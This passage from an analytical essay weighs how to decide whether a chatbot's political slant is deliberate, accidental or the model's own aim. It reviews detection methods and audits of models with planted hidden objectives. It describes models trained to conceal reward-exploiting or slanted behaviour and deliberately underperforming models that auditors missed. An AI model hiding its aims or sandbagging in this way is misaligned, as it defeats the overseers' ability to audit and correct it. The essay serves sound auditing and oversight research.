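The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the people who decide usually bear only some of them. Suppose a developer pays the full cost of an audit but bears only 3 of the 19 points that a miss costs, and its users bear the rest. The developer's threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so it would refuse an audit at 17%. A politician might bear only 2 of the 80 points that a false accusation costs, and lose 20 points of political advantage by staying silent. The politician's threshold is 2/22, or about 9%, so he or she would make the accusation at the same 17%. Self-interest can therefore lead to both a false dismissal and a false accusation from the same evidence. It would help if someone other than the developer could order an audit, and if accusers had to publish the tests they relied on.

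People also disagree about how bad each error is. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm of a treatment by a weight that reflects how much the patient minds it, so two patients with the same disease can have different thresholds. A group that has to make one decision can instead ask how much its view of the harms would have to change to alter that decision. At a 17% chance of real steering, an accusation makes sense only if staying silent about real steering is at least about five times as bad as a false accusation. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad and someone who thinks a false accusation is four times worse would both decide against accusing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

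An unlikely catastrophe can outweigh the other losses. Suppose missed steering has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster with a loss of 10 million points. That adds 1,000 points to the expected loss from a miss and lowers the audit threshold from 5% to about 0.1%. The 1% prior is already above that threshold, so the investigator should then audit every chatbot without waiting for a slant.

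That conclusion is reasonable if audits are cheap, but the method can lead to absurd results. Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defence of fanaticism* that expected value theory ranks even the tiniest chance of an outcome above a guaranteed, moderately good one, as long as the unlikely outcome is good enough. The same applies to terrible outcomes, so anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster can justify any precaution. Not every small probability leads to this problem, though. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks. The difficulty with chatbots is more that nobody has a good way to estimate the probability than that it is small.

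C_miss should include only damage that the action would prevent. An audit might stop a model with a dangerous aim, but a press conference about it probably wouldn't, so the extra 1,000 points shouldn't be counted when deciding whether to make an accusation. Counting them would lower the accusation threshold from 80% to about 7%, which would make an accusation seem justified at 17%. A false accusation could also lead to disaster, for example if it helped a government take control of what chatbots tell people about politics.

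### Evidence that separates the causes

A test is useful only if its result could change what people do. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this point about medical tests. Another questionnaire that finds an ordinary left-leaning slant can't raise an investigator's estimate from 1.2% to 5%. Other kinds of evidence could, though most are better at locating a slant than at showing its cause.

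#### Repeated and paraphrased tests

Repeated testing helps rule out noise. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 31) that this average isn't distinguishable from zero.

Paraphrases and translations can show what the slant depends on. When Gurgurov and colleagues compared all 91 pairs of their 14 languages, the larger Aya Expanse model's answers on the social scale differed significantly in 53 pairs. Different wordings within a language made little difference, so the questionnaire's wording doesn't explain those gaps, and something specific to each language probably does. A study by Urman and Makhortykh, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites, found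 that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. This gap can't be noise, but it could come from a company rule for Russian speakers, from Russian training text, or from safety training that works differently in Russian.

If a slant appears suddenly, its timing is a clue. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a method for detecting a changed system prompt from a chatbot's answers alone. It works in four steps:

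1. Ask the chatbot the same questions many times on two occasions.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each occasion.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two occasions many times, and count how often chance alone makes the averages at least as different.

In one experiment, the changed prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention that belief. Although the questions were about politics in general and not the theory, the method still classified 98% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the model. With versions of Grok 4's real system prompt, the method classified all 50 cases correctly, including 13 in which nothing had changed.

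This would be an easy way to notice a change like the one xAI made in July 2025. However, any update that alters the answers could set it off, including one that makes them fairer, and it would miss a slant that was there from the start. At Kröger and Barkett's 5% significance level, a daily check would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. An investigator can use an alarm to decide when to ask the company what it changed, but the alarm doesn't establish the company's motive.

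#### Training records

Records are the best evidence of what a company wanted, if they include instructions to raters, decisions about filters and the reasons for changing a prompt. The training text alone is weaker evidence. Ceron and colleagues found the same left-leaning imbalance in three models chosen because their training data did not overlap. Policy positions were also very similar across the collections used for the first stage of training. A developer that gathers a lot of English web text will therefore probably end up with this imbalance, so finding it in a company's data is hardly evidence of intent. A collection far more one-sided than those of other companies would be more suspicious, as would a filter that removed only one party's arguments.

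Even complete records might not reveal a model's own aim, because nobody at the company would have chosen it. But they would help rule out other causes. If no instruction, filter or rating explains why a chatbot favours its maker, it becomes somewhat more likely that the model has its own aim, and also that the bias is an ordinary by-product nobody noticed.

#### Retraining without a suspected source

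Investigators can test a suspected source by removing it and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted errors, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The researchers removed the ten training examples that seemed to contribute most to each error and retrained the model, which then repeated the errors less often.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied the idea to misalignment. Models trained on text that included ordinary discussion of AI behaved worse than models trained without it. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the text, raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It also shows that misalignment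 can be a by-product of training text, so finding that a behavior arose by accident doesn't rule out a dangerous disposition.

Cost is the main obstacle. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings. A developer could more easily repeat only the post-training, leaving out one set of ratings or rules at a time. Post-training is also a promising place to look, since it moved several models to the left in Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison. But if removing a group of documents made the slant disappear, that would show only that the documents caused it, not whether someone had planted them or they were there by chance.

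#### Internal analysis

Researchers can also look for a slant inside a model. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model processes text in 32 layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each layer, Tam trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a Republican or a Democrat had written a tweet. The classifier for layer 18 defines a direction, a weighted combination of the numbers that tends to be higher for Republican tweets. A random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one about 94.5% of the time.

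Tam then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it was writing. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive coverage for every American when pushed left. A push to the right made it predict "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attribute this to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation Tam could not trace. The push also changed answers that weren't explicitly political. When asked where to move, the model suggested cities like Portland and Seattle in one direction and Oklahoma City and Omaha in the other. Its advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same.

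So the direction influences what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model wants anything. A model needs some internal representation of partisan language to summarise a debate fairly, and it was the researcher who pushed the model along that direction. Tam attributes the bias to a series of reasonable design choices and calls it structural, not intentional. That is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it either, because a slant that Meta had ordered could have the same internal representation.

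A follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), used the same method on Llama. The model's internal scores on 84 prompts were almost all on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two-thirds of the average score came from a constant that reflected the congressional tweets used to build the analysis. Among the model's own features, the largest contribution came from one for a formal style with numbered points, which happened to be more common in Republicans' tweets. Someone who had stopped at the first result could have wrongly announced that Meta's model was secretly Republican.

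### Audits of models with planted aims

Researchers test whether auditors can find a hidden aim by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it. This is the most encouraging evidence that an audit can identify an aim and not just a pattern of answers, but it comes from one model with a planted objective. In a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

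Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests repeatable by building 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Several behaviours are slants, including scepticism about laws that regulate AI, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and self-promotion. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose the behaviours. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about what was planted. It succeeded if any guess was right.

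With ordinary questioning alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals generally did worse than the best forms of questioning, but they sometimes helped a great deal. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the slant in one of 16 runs with ordinary questioning, and in eight of 16 when it could also see which internal features were active.

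These rates affect the decision threshold. In the worked example, an audit costs 1 point and prevents 20 points of damage if it finds the steering. If auditors find it only 35.5% of the time, the audit is worthwhile when

p > 1 / (0.355 × 20) ≈ 14%

A suspicion of 17% barely justifies the audit. With a success rate of 22.2%, the threshold rises to about 23%, so 17% is no longer enough. A stronger agent or a human team would probably do better, so investing in audit methods may be more useful than debating the exact prior.

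A successful audit in this benchmark would still be weak grounds for an accusation. The agent could make ten guesses, get nine wrong, and still count as successful. Every model also had something planted in it, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report a hidden aim in a model that had none. One tool pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty, and they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agent then wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. An investigator who gets a chatbot to confess to manipulation should therefore treat the confession as a lead to check.

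Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves, because the extra training leaves clear traces. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by using Chinese models that their developers actually trained to censor political subjects. Auditors would also find it harder to identify intent in a model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

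### Responses that leave the cause open

Nobody has to wait for an audit before reducing the harm. Whether to correct a slant depends on how likely the answers are to mislead people, which a tester can often establish from the answers alone. Phan and colleagues evened out a small model's political answers without first learning why they were uneven. A company can do the same and say only that the answers were lopsided and that it has changed them.

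The objection is that a correction may hide the cause and destroy the evidence. In a follow-up that supports this worry, Tam compared five internal features linked to partisan talking points in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one, which wrote balanced answers. Yet the partisan direction was still there, and pushing hard enough along it brought the partisan text back. Tam suggests that a long conversation with an obviously partisan user might have a similar effect, but did not test this.

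Correcting the slant is still reasonable, since users are better off with balanced answers in the meantime. But before changing anything, a developer should save a complete copy of the old model, its system prompt and the test results. Storage is cheap, and auditors could then investigate the slant even after users had stopped seeing it.

A company can also disclose what it knows, including its system prompts, its test results and any slant it has found but not yet fixed. Federal buyers can already ask for some of this. Disclosure doesn't require accusing anyone, and it lets outsiders check whether a slant resulted from a decision. But a company can disclose only what it has measured, and a model's own aim would not appear in any document. Most users will never read the disclosures, and a company might treat a published warning as permission to leave the slant in place. Disclosure therefore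 helps investigators more than the people the slant misleads.

Aviation is a model for getting people to report problems early. In the United States, pilots and others can report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. A similar system for AI could let engineers report a slant they noticed, or a prompt change that went wrong, without risking punishment for themselves or their company. xAI's staff might have used one after the first unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, before the second.

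The aviation analogy has weaknesses. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, while an engineer loses nothing if a chatbot misleads voters. Near misses are also distinct events, whereas a slant may build up over months of training with no single moment that anyone would think to report. Most seriously, a company could report a deliberate slant as an accident and gain protection from penalties. Aviation excludes deliberate violations for this reason, and a reporting system for AI would have to do the same. It could still accept reports without assigning fault, and leave that to an investigator if other evidence of intent turned up.

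Penalties for manipulation should require a finding of intent, because they do the most harm if they are wrong. A suitable legal standard is "clear and convincing evidence", which American courts use for weighty civil decisions such as committing someone to a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this means a probability of about 75% to 80%, close to the threshold for an accusation in the worked example. The finding would also have to identify who had the intent. If an outside party had planted propaganda, fining the developer for manipulation would punish the wrong party. If the aim was the model's own, the remedy would be to retrain or withdraw the model.

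The objection to this rule is that it rewards companies for not looking for slant. Intent is hard to prove when a company never tests for slant and keeps few records, whereas a company that investigates itself creates the evidence against it. Regulators could reduce this problem with separate, smaller penalties for destroying records, lying to investigators and failing to correct a harmful slant after a warning. None would require proof that anyone had wanted the slant.
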